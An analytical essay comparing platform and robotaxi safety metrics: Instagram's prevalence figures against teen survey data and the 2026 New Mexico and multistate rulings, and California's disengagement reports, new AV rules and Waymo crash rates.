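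That revision nearly halved the most alarming rate, and other rates were probably revised too. The exhibit's rates for bullying and negative comparison are well below those in the email, for both girls and boys. The exhibit's split by gender leaves out the quarter or so of users whose gender Instagram didn't know, so the rates for all users could differ somewhat. Even at the lower rate, about one in eight of the youngest users reported receiving an unwanted sexual advance in a single week.

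Bejar also told Meta's leaders that only 1% of the people with a bad experience reported the content, and that only 2% of those who reported it got it taken down. Out of 10,000 users, about 5,100 would have had a bad experience in a given week, 51 would have reported it and one would have got the content taken down. This overstates the failure a little, since the 5,100 include people who complained of advertisements or crashes and had no offending post to report. Even so, too few people report bad experiences for a platform to rely on user reports to find out how often they happen.

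The survey has other weaknesses. About a third of respondents dropped out before the last question, which asked their age, so the age breakdown covers only those who finished. The 2021 results show that bad experiences were common and that many were of kinds prevalence was never designed to count, but a single round alone cannot show that users' experiences got worse while prevalence was low. Instagram planned a second round for December 2021, and it also put some of the questions to a holdout group of users who had not received recent changes.

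### Are the surveys reliable?

Meta objects to using such surveys to measure what is on its platforms. In February 2026 a court filing made public parts of a deposition by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* (Rozen, 2026, Reuters) reported that nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 had told Meta they saw unwanted nudity or sexual images on Instagram. About 8% had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to. Mosseri testified that Meta generally does not share survey results and that self-reports are "notoriously problematic". Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, pointed out that the 19% came from a survey of users' experiences, not a review of posts. He also said the survey was from 2021, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026). The date and wording match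 the BEEF survey, so these figures are almost certainly further results from it.

Stone's distinction is fair. A survey records what people noticed, remembered and minded. Some people will misdate last month's incident to the past week, and two teenagers may disagree about whether a remark was a sexual advance. The drop from 24.4% to 13% suggests the analysis can also go wrong.

But prevalence rests on human judgement too, and the training of a few reviewers changed one of its figures by half. More importantly, prevalence would not measure people's experiences even if the survey were unreliable. An obvious first step in finding out whether a 14-year-old felt harassed is to ask them, and reviewing posts gives indirect evidence at best. Meta seems to have seen the need for both kinds of data, since it designed the BEEF survey and used it to track its progress.

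A survey from outside the company gives a rough check. In *Measurement of American adolescents' experiences of online harms*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative panel of 482 Americans aged 13 to 17 between February and December 2025. They asked about experiences in the past four weeks, both offline and on 20 online platforms.

| In the past four weeks | Online | Offline |
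|---|---|---|
| Saw unwanted sexual images | 13.5% | 2.0% |
| Saw violent imagery | 10.5% | 1.6% |
| Met with content encouraging self-harm | 9.6% | 5.1% |

With 482 respondents, the 13.5% has a margin of error of at least three percentage points. It is lower than Instagram's 19%, even though it covers many more platforms and a longer period than the one week in the BEEF survey's main results. The two groups differ in age, Instagram's sample was not limited to the United States, and the surveys were four years apart, during which Instagram may have improved. An in-app survey may also reach heavy users more easily. Neither figure is precise enough to quote to the decimal point. Still, the outside survey supports the broad finding that such experiences are common among teenagers. It also found a gap between girls and boys similar to Instagram's, with 29.1% of girls and 15.5% of boys having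 felt worse about themselves because of what others posted or sent.

Prevalence is around 0.1 per cent, while survey rates are often above 10 per cent. Most of the gap has three causes, one of them arithmetic.

### Harms that no rule defines

Before 2015, when Bejar ran Facebook's user-protection group, well over 90% of the issues that people reported broke no company policy. In half of the cases that teenagers flagged as their most intense bad experiences, staff who reviewed the content found it benign. A party photo might look innocent to a reviewer but humiliate a classmate who wasn't invited. Facebook's rules and reporting tools have changed since then, and some people report posts simply because they disagree with them. But the problem exists whatever the exact percentage, because no sensible rule could forbid photos like that one.

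Bejar's group instead built a tool that asked teenagers what was happening and how strongly they felt about it, then offered help based on their answers. At first, 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds finished the questions. After the group reworked the tool with teenagers, 82% did, even though the new version had more steps. The group concluded that the best test of such a tool was to ask people whether they had got the help they needed, which is an outcome measure. According to Bejar, the tools for bullied teenagers had disappeared by the time he returned in 2019, and nobody on Instagram's safety team knew of the earlier work.

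Prevalence also leaves out what the platform itself does, because the rules apply to users' posts and not to the notifications Instagram sends or the accounts it recommends. Misweighting would show up in those notifications and recommendations. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites several internal documents on this point. A diagram in a May 2020 presentation showed fewer notifications leading to fewer sessions, and fewer sessions leading to less time spent. In an August 2022 presentation, Meta's staff reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week behaved in ways associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% were on the app at hours when they would probably otherwise have been asleep.

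A notification at two in the morning breaks no content rule. If it brings a teenager back to the app, engagement goes up and the teenager loses sleep, but the prevalence of violating content doesn't change. This corresponds to the system in the eight-unit example that gives well-being a weight of 0.25. How much weight Meta gave to teenagers' sleep is in dispute. Its lawyers argued in New Mexico that it designs its apps to connect friends and family and that investing in safety is good for business. The problem isn't limited to Meta. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 28.3% of Instagram users blamed Instagram for disrupted sleep, and 42.8% of TikTok users blamed TikTok. The figure was 11.3% for text messaging and 0.6% for email.

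Recommendations can also do harm when no post breaks a rule. In June 2019 Meta tested what Instagram recommended to people who behaved inappropriately towards children, and found that 26% of the accounts recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. In an internal chat from October 2020, an employee blamed one feature, People You May Know, for 80% of the forbidden connections between adults and minors. Reviewing a sample of viewed posts, however carefully, would not reveal the danger of introducing an adult to a child, because neither may have posted anything forbidden.

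### Private messages

According to the BEEF survey, 68.6% of unwanted sexual advances arrived through direct messages or chat, and 93.8% came from people the recipient did not know. Of contact from fake accounts, 73.1% arrived through messages. Mosseri likewise testified that people send most sexually explicit images privately.

Prevalence is suited to posts, which reviewers can look at because users have shown them to an audience. Measuring it in private messages would require strangers to read a random sample of people's conversations, and as Mosseri said, "A lot of people don't want us reading their messages". Users value both privacy and safety, and a better moderation team would not resolve the conflict between them.

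Platforms can avoid much of this problem by asking the recipients, who have already read the message and can choose to pass it on. Bejar proposed putting a visible "unwanted contact" button in every messaging feature, followed by options in words a teenager would use, such as "it's gross". As far as he could determine in September 2023, Instagram still gave minors no way to flag a conversation as an unwanted sexual advance.

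Meta publishes one figure that includes private contact, the number of reports of suspected child exploitation it sends to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house. Reports of inappropriate interactions with children across Facebook, Instagram and Threads rose from over 486,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to over 660,000 in the fourth. As with the reported leaks at Texas City, the rise may reflect more abuse or better detection.

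### Views and people

The rest of the gap would exist even if the rules covered everything and reviewers could see it all, because prevalence is a share of views, while surveys report a share of people.

If 0.1% of views on a platform are of violating content, a user who sees 1,000 posts a week has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one violating post that week (1 − 0.999^1000, assuming views are independent). The chance is 18% for someone who sees 200 posts a week and over 99% for someone who sees 5,000. At Instagram's latest figure for violent and graphic content, 0.14–0.15%, the user who sees 1,000 posts has a 75–78% chance.

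In reality, violating views are clustered rather than independent, because people see more of what they follow, search for and linger on. Suppose again that everyone sees 1,000 posts a week and that prevalence is 0.1%. That is an average of one violating view per person per week.

| How the violating views are spread | Weekly violating views for the most exposed group | Users with at least one |
|---|---|---|
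| Exactly one for each user | 1 | 100% |
| Independently at random | varies | 63% |
| Half of them go to 5% of users | about 10 | 44% |
| All of them go to 5% of users | 20 | 5% |
| All of them go to 0.1% of users | 1,000 | 0.1% |

If each user views 1,000 posts a week, a prevalence of 0.1% could mean that every user sees one violating post a week, or that one user in a thousand sees only violating posts. If violating posts were spread at random, about 63% of users would see at least one each week. A perfectly even spread would raise that share to 100%, but with clustering the true share is very probably lower than 63%. Clustering means that fewer people are affected, but each of them sees more violating posts.

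Whether harmful posts do more damage when a few users see many of them or many users see a few depends on the harm. A single violent image may be worse for a child who stumbles on it than for an adult who looks for such things. For posts that promote self-harm, concentrated exposure is surely more dangerous. The two patterns also need different remedies, because better filtering for everyone does little for a small group whose recommendations keep showing them harmful posts.

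Use is very uneven. In *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters*, Lubin (2026) quotes a 2017 email in which Mosseri remarked that 1.3% of people in the United States spending over 30 hours a week on Instagram "sounds like a lot". Between 2020 and 2024, the most active 1% of New Mexico's teenagers still spent more than 30 hours a week on Facebook and Instagram. Lubin, who testified for the state as an expert witness, argues that the average user is the wrong person to study. Heavy users have many more chances to see something harmful, though they are not necessarily the people who are harmed.

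Meta could publish the share of users with at least one violating view in a week, and the share with at least ten. This would take more work than measuring prevalence, since people or software would have to assess most of what each sampled person saw. It seems feasible, because the data plan for the BEEF survey already listed, for each respondent, a seven-day count of views that Instagram's software had classed as likely to provoke negative comparison.

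### New Mexico's jury and judge

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in December 2023. The state alleged that Meta had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and about their effects on children's mental health. The state's evidence included an undercover investigation that used accounts posing as children. Meta replied that it discloses the risks and works to remove harmful material, but acknowledged that some gets through.

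On 24 March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act through false or misleading statements and "unconscionable" trade practices. *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (Lee, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that the jury considered specific statements about safety by Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety. The jury also went through a checklist of things Meta had allegedly failed to disclose, including how common content about teen suicide was. It could reach this verdict without finding that Meta had miscalculated any prevalence figure. A correct percentage can still mislead people who think it measures how safe their children are, much as BP's executives thought the injury rate measured the refinery's safety.

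The penalty against Meta in the New Mexico case was $375 million, for 75,000 violations at $5,000 each. The judge had told the jury to count everyone under 18 in the state who used the platform because they lacked proper information about its alleged risks, or who would have stayed away if they had had it. The jury therefore counted violations by young person, whereas Meta counts them by post in its own reports. Instagram averaged about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico between 2018 and 2024.

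The second phase concerned harm to the public rather than the accuracy of Meta's statements. On 6 August 2026 Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid, deciding without a jury, ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* reports that he found the platforms to be "a significant contributing cause" of a teen mental health crisis in the state and found that they facilitated child sexual exploitation. The new fund brought Meta's total liability in New Mexico to $942 million, according to DW.

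The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's ruling comes closest, of all the evidence on Meta, to a finding that the people a platform serves ended up worse off. The court relied partly on public health data showing that major depressive episodes among the state's young people more than doubled between 2013/14 and 2022/23, and that the adolescent suicide rate was 31% higher in 2019–2023 than in 2009–2013. These trends don't show how much of the change was due to Instagram rather than to poverty, violence or a shortage of psychiatrists, all of which the judge acknowledged in some form. He drew on the Surgeon General's advisories, expert witnesses and Meta's internal research for the link to social media. His finding of "a significant contributing cause" is a legal one, and it doesn't establish how much better off New Mexico's teenagers would be without the platforms.

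Several of Biedscheid's orders deal with things that prevalence doesn't measure. For users under 18 in New Mexico, Meta must hide like counts, stop most notifications at night and during school, and cap use of Facebook and Instagram at 90 hours a month. That cap, about 21 hours a week, would limit only the most active 1% of teenagers. Meta must also provide a prominent way to report unwanted sexual advances, with a human review within 48 hours. Biedscheid declined to restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or the recommendation algorithms in general. The state had also asked for an independent monitor, according to KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M for youth harm abatement* (2026). Meta said it would appeal the verdict and the nuisance ruling.

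### The settlement with the states

In a larger case, a coalition of states alleged in federal court that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to drive compulsive use by children and teenagers and had misled the public about the risks. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026 and ended without any finding when the parties announced a settlement eight days later. The judge approved the consent judgment the same day (Mealey's, 2026, *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL*). It covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

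Meta will pay up to about $17 billion, of which roughly $5 billion depends on its competitors accepting similar restrictions. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the main changes for users under 18, including a default limit of two hours a day, a block between midnight and 6 a.m. that only a parent can lift, hidden like counts, and an optional feed without personalised recommendations. Teenagers will also get a better way to report harmful content, and Meta must respond to 90% of those reports within six hours.

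All of these are constraints, and most limit things that Meta's content rules never covered. A time limit could help in the same way as the minimum for well-being in the eight-unit example. The six-hour deadline is more doubtful because it creates a new compliance score, which Meta could keep high with quick replies that help nobody. Asking Bejar's old question, whether the person got help, would reveal this.

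The settlement also provides for an independent auditor. Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, describes this as one of the enforcement powers that the states negotiated and New Mexico could not get. The public accounts are less clear about what the auditor will check. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, write that the auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data to evaluate how Meta implements the terms. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta has to draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. California's announcement also describes the auditor's role as overseeing compliance, while the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) expects the auditor and the states to assess the efficacy of the new features as well as their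 implementation.

Implementation is therefore certain, and some check on efficacy seems likely. But a feature can be effective without improving the outcome people care about. The night-time block may keep every teenager off Instagram after midnight while many stay awake on another app. The settlement partly addresses this, since the block would expand to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. if other platforms agreed to similar terms. Finding out whether teenagers slept more, however, would require measuring their sleep.

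Bejar, who testified at the Oakland trial, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta needs obligations tied to results. He also said that someone independent must measure the harm young people experience. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that studies platform safety, welcomed the auditor but noted that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents will not be able to see what the auditor found about Instagram's safety.

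## What did disengagement counts say about self-driving cars?

California's reports on self-driving cars were public, unlike the audits of Meta. From 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies that tested these cars on public roads to report their *disengagements* once a year. Journalists ranked the companies by test miles per disengagement. The DMV dropped the requirement in April 2026 because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

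The old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of self-driving mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For a car with nobody at the wheel, the second reason covered any deactivation needed for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public. The rule did not require a report when a test driver took over for other reasons, such as to park for lunch.

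A disengagement is a *warning sign*, an event that may come before harm, like an overdue valve inspection at one of BP's refineries. It doesn't break any traffic rule, but people came to use disengagement counts as a compliance score by treating each mile without one as a test the car had passed.

### How a safety log became a ranking

In the 2018 reports, Waymo, Google's self-driving arm, had the fewest disengagements per mile and Apple had the most. Waymo's cars drove 1.26 million miles with 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 miles, which Automotive Fleet converted to more than 11,000 miles per disengagement. Apple had about 872 per 1,000 miles, or one every 1.1 miles. MacRumors read these figures as a ranking in its headline, *Apple Reports Self-Driving Car Disengagements to DMV, Earns Worst Rank* (2019). Three years later, Choi's *California DMV Stats Reveal Autonomous Driving Safety Efforts*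 called the annual reports "essentially a sign of how safe these machines are" and presented them as a view of how the companies were competing for dominance.

The DMV kept warning against using disengagement counts to rank companies. In February 2020 its spokesman told reporters that the reports were not meant for comparing companies or drawing broad conclusions about their technology, according to Claims Journal (2020). Waymo said the metric gave no relevant insight into its system's abilities. Kyle Vogt, founder and chief technology officer of General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, called it "a myth" that disengagements meaningfully signal whether a car is ready for commercial use. A year later Cruise still publicized its own figure, announcing on its blog that it had averaged "only one reportable disengagement per 28,520 miles" in 2020.

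Apple's disengagement rate was nearly 10,000 times Waymo's, and a gap that large probably reflects some real difference in how much help the cars needed. But near the top of the ranking, the counts were too small to separate one company from another. A company that drove 500,000 test miles at Cruise's 2020 rate would have had about 18 disengagements. If they happened independently, the 95% confidence interval for the company's true rate would run from one per 46,900 miles to one per 17,600.

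The last annual report came out in February 2026. In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the California DMV said companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on the state's public roads between 1 December 2024 and 30 November 2025. It repeated that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". By then, nearly half of the test miles, 4.192 million, had no driver in the car, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. This made disengagement counts even harder to interpret, because a cautious human can take over early only in tests with a driver in the car.

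### How the figure can rise while the driving stays the same

Suppose a company drives 100,000 test miles a year, half on city streets and half on freeways. Its cars disengage once every 1,000 miles in the city and once every 10,000 miles on freeways. The company then makes four successive changes without altering the software.

| Change | Miles reported | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
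|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 55 | 1,818 |
| Freeways make up 80% of the miles | 100,000 | 28 | 3,571 |
| The company stops counting a quarter of takeovers | 100,000 | 21 | 4,762 |
| Safety drivers wait longer, and a third of the remaining situations resolve themselves | 100,000 | 14 | 7,143 |
| Half of the city miles move to another state | 90,000 | 9 | 10,000 |

The disengagement figure is now five and a half times better, although the car drives exactly as it did before. Testing has probably become more dangerous, because safety drivers who wait longer to take over will sometimes wait too long.

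Of the four changes, a narrower reading of which takeovers count is the best documented. Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports*, which covers the year to November 2017, notes that the definition left some room for interpretation, and that some companies reported events while others left out nearly identical ones. Even the DMV's statement of reasons doesn't match the rule. It describes the old duty as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", but the rule covered only failures and takeovers that safety required. A company that followed the DMV's description would have reported many more disengagements than one that followed the rule.

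It is also well documented that companies tested outside California, but not that they did so to improve the figure. The reports covered only testing on California's public roads, so they didn't show the public any testing done in other states, on private roads or in simulation. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that self-driving trucks advanced a long way in Texas while California effectively barred them, which is reason enough to test there. Pony.ai, another robotaxi developer, moved its operations out of California after twice losing its permit. For one earlier reporting year, 18 permit holders told the DMV that they had done no testing on the state's public roads, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles*. Some of them may have been testing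 elsewhere and others not at all.

The other two changes, choosing easier roads and telling safety drivers to intervene less, are only possibilities. A public ranking gives a company some reason to make them, but that incentive is not evidence that any company did. Cruise's 2019 figures show why the mix of roads matters. Its miles per disengagement rose by 134% while its test miles almost doubled, so the number of disengagements must have fallen by only 15–20%. The whole improvement was real if the added miles were as hard as the old ones, but some of it was not if they were easier, and the ratio doesn't show which was the case. The 2020 reports helped to answer such questions. The Robot Report noted that the DMV had, for the first time, published where each disengagement happened and whether the driver or the system had started it.

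A careful company can also look bad for the same reasons. If it moves its tests to crowded streets to find weaknesses in its software, or tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, its miles per disengagement fall. The DMV gave this as one reason for the change, saying it wanted data on actual performance rather than on "conservative safety practices".

Even an honest count would give every disengagement the same weight. In October 2021, the system in a Pony.ai test vehicle shut itself off because of tiny rounding errors, and the car hit a centre divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds. The ratio counts that event the same as a takeover by a nervous driver on an empty road.

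### The driving that the reports left out

California issues separate permits for testing and for *deployment*, which includes carrying passengers for money. Companies had to report disengagements only from testing. Under the 2018 rules, a company needed a deployment permit to charge passengers, so it did not have to report disengagements from its paid service.

Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. Federal rules still required crash reports from deployed cars, but the state had no regular source of data on problems short of a crash. The California State Assembly paper says that the DMV knew of cars stuck in traffic lanes only from social media and the news.

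Disengagement reports leave out stops during paid service, so even an accurate report would have missed those that occurred during the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025. Traffic signals went dark, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive in person. Waymo has since updated its software to handle dark signals better.

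*CA AB3061*, a bill from the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session, would have required manufacturers to report disengagements, collisions and traffic violations in both testing and deployment. The DMV instead abolished disengagement reports in 2026, when they still covered only test driving.

### Cruise

Cruise was doing very well on miles per disengagement, a measure its founder had called a myth. The company put its figure for the second half of 2020 at more than 60,000.

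In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, allowed Cruise to expand its commercial service to all hours. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine. San Francisco's transport authority had already described driverless cars blocking lanes for minutes to hours in a January letter opposing an expansion by Waymo. It said reported incidents were probably a fraction of the total, since most happened late at night when few people were around to notice.

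The DMV's only formal powers were to suspend or revoke a permit. It did not want to stop Cruise altogether, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet.

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped at first, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise lost its permits for deployment and driverless testing after claims that it had misrepresented the crash by pausing a video before the dragging. It never regained permission to operate without a human driver. General Motors later stopped funding the company, and in February 2025 the robotaxi service announced that it would not return.

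The disengagement figures could not have predicted these events. A safety driver will normally take over after the car hits someone, so test miles with a driver on board give almost no evidence of what the car would do next on its own. A car can freeze at an intersection without disengaging, and a ratio of miles to takeovers doesn't measure how long a fire engine has to wait behind it. No driving statistic measures whether a company is candid with its regulator, the issue that led to the loss of the permits.

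There is also no sign that a wish to improve the disengagement figures led to the blocked streets or the dragging, and the Assembly's account of the case does not connect them. The published figures describe test driving in 2019 and 2020, while the incidents happened in a driverless service three years later. Nobody can tell from either whether Cruise's cars were becoming safer or more dangerous per mile, so the case does not show a score improving while outcomes got worse. It supports only the narrower conclusion that an excellent disengagement figure did not rule out serious faults, because the figure could not detect them.

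Some of those faults might count as misweighting. A car that stops whenever the situation is unclear reduces its own risk of a crash but holds up everyone behind it. California's rules call a stable stop of this kind a "minimal risk condition". That may well be true for the car's passengers, but an ambulance crew stuck behind the car would give more weight to keeping the lane clear.

### The rules of April 2026

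On 28 April 2026 the California DMV adopted new rules, summarised in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules replace disengagement reports with several separate kinds of report, only some of which count broken rules or record outcomes.

| What companies or police report | Kind of measure | Testing | Deployment |
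|---|---|---|---|
| Notices of noncompliance with traffic law | Rule count | Yes | Yes |
| System failures | Warning sign | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Warning sign | Monthly | No |
| Immobilisations | Outcome, but a narrow one | Monthly, driverless only | Quarterly |
| Crashes | Outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Miles travelled | Denominator for the others | Monthly | Quarterly |

Sources give different dates for when police could begin issuing notices. The Assembly's paper gives 1 January 2026, which cannot be right under these rules because the DMV adopted them almost four months later. The adopted text, in the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives 1 July 2026, and so do two law firms' summaries, Sidley's and Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

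Other parts of the rules started later, though the text gives no later start for crash reports. For test vehicles, reports on system failures, immobilisations, miles and braking became compulsory 120 days after the rules took effect, which is 26 August 2026 if counted from 28 April. For deployed vehicles, the first quarterly reports cover July to September 2026, the first full calendar quarter after the effective date. There will therefore be no full year of comparable data before the second half of 2027.

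**System failures** directly replace disengagements. A company must report each time a test driver took over because a malfunction prevented the system from driving reliably. The new count excludes the precautionary takeovers that made the old one hard to interpret. The DMV says "stakeholders" asked for the change to avoid burdensome reporting of routine switch-offs. It does not name them, but the companies that had to file the reports had the most obvious reason to ask.

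The new definition closes a loophole by requiring companies to report a failure even if a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have followed. But someone at the company still decides whether a takeover was a response to a malfunction or a precaution, which is another loophole. The definition may also miss bad judgement, which is how misweighting in a driving system would often appear. If a car with working sensors and software moves too aggressively into a crossing and the safety driver brakes, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned.

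A company must report **hard braking** when the system slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour), braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. This definition leaves companies less discretion than "disengagement" did, because software can apply it to the car's own records.

The reason to collect data on hard braking is that other drivers run into cars that brake without warning. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to research cited in the Assembly's paper. The federal road safety regulator investigated Cruise over inappropriate hard braking and closed the case in August 2024, after a software recall.

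But hard braking is sometimes right, such as when a child runs into the road. Companies must therefore report what object triggered it, with "no recognized object" as one possible answer. A rise in that category would be much more worrying than a rise in the total. If the total became a public ranking, as miles per disengagement did, companies would have a reason to make their cars brake more gently, even when a child is in the way. The threshold also excludes slower streets, where many pedestrians are. Companies must report braking events monthly during testing and submit those from the previous 12 months when they apply for a deployment permit, but the rules require no regular braking reports once a car is deployed.

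**Immobilisation** reports come closest to measuring what went wrong in San Francisco. An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Each report records how many minutes the stop lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire or police station, interfered with an emergency scene, or stood on rail tracks. The reports measure outcomes because they record effects on other people. San Francisco's transport, police and fire agencies welcomed the requirement in their joint comments on the draft (SFMTA, 2025).

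But a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives away by itself does not seem to meet the definition. Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips after the blackout, so many of the 1,593 stops might not have counted, even though they held up traffic. The count can also go up for reasons unrelated to the software. In 2023, activists disabled cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

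**Notices of noncompliance** are the only measure in the list that counts apparent rule violations. An officer who sees a self-driving car apparently break a traffic law can issue a notice to the manufacturer, which must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. If the officer did not make a traffic stop, the police must also send the DMV a copy. After a traffic stop, the DMV relies on the manufacturer to forward the notice, and the Assembly's paper points out that it is unclear how police could check that it did. The paper also notes that a notice carries no set penalty, whereas a human driver would pay a fine and could eventually lose their licence.

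The number of notices will depend on how hard anyone looks, as it did with BP's overdue inspections, and dividing by miles travelled does not correct for that. But the mileage reports give the other counts a denominator, and they cover deployed cars for the first time.

**Crash reports** are the clearest outcome measure of the group. Companies must now send the DMV the same crash reports they send to the federal regulator, for both testing and deployment, and must keep doing so even if the federal government ends its own requirement.

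The rules also let the DMV limit a company's fleet, area, road types or hours, which is a step between a voluntary agreement and a ban. It can do this immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. On 11 November 2026, the DMV used this power to bar Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In a separate incident on Highway 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo said that the Highway 101 incidents had involved no collisions or injuries, and that it had also temporarily restricted its freeway driving in other markets while it evaluated its performance.

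The DMV acted on a warning sign before there was any bad outcome to measure. The new routine reports probably would not have alerted it. A deployed car that drives smoothly into a construction zone and out again has not crashed, become immobilised or had a system failure in which someone took over. Unless a police officer saw the car and wrote a notice, the quarterly reports could include only the miles it drove.

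## Do crash rates show what disengagement counts did not?

A crash rate, the number of crashes per mile driven, measures an outcome, which a disengagement count does not. Waymo's driverless cars have a much lower crash rate than human drivers. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes, and outside researchers have reached a similar result. But the cars have not driven enough miles to show whether they are involved in fewer deaths, and a crash rate leaves out several other kinds of problems they have caused.

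### How to compare a robotaxi with a human driver

Comparing the fleet with human drivers requires only the number of crashes and miles driven for each, but it is hard to make the two sets of figures comparable.

The first difficulty is that self-driving car companies and human drivers report different kinds of crashes. Until June 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, required companies to report almost any contact, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to report only crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those. Waymo therefore compares only crashes in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off, which both sets of records cover fairly well.

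NHTSA estimates that even among injury crashes, 32% are never reported to police, so Waymo raises its human benchmark to compensate. Dividing the number of recorded injury crashes by 0.68 increases it by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes human drivers look a little better on those than they are.

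The comparison also depends on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's record counts each of its own cars that crashes, so it should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles. Using the crash rate instead would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

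Some streets are much more dangerous than others. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers covers passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. By this method, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

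### Waymo's own figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table shows Waymo's published rates. The counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages, and the intervals are calculated from those counts, treating the human benchmark as exact.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Approximate counts | Reduction (95% interval) |
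|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 against 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 against 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 against 437 | 82% (77–85%) |

These figures include every crash in which another road user or object touched a moving Waymo car, whoever was at fault. The largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes against a benchmark of 404. It had 7 with pedestrians against 93, and 9 with cyclists against 65. Rear-end collisions were only 48% below the benchmark, at 88 against 169, and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

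The serious-injury figure depends on very few events. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has the police report, and marks it "unknown" until then. Two more confirmed cases would lower the reduction from 95% to about 91%.

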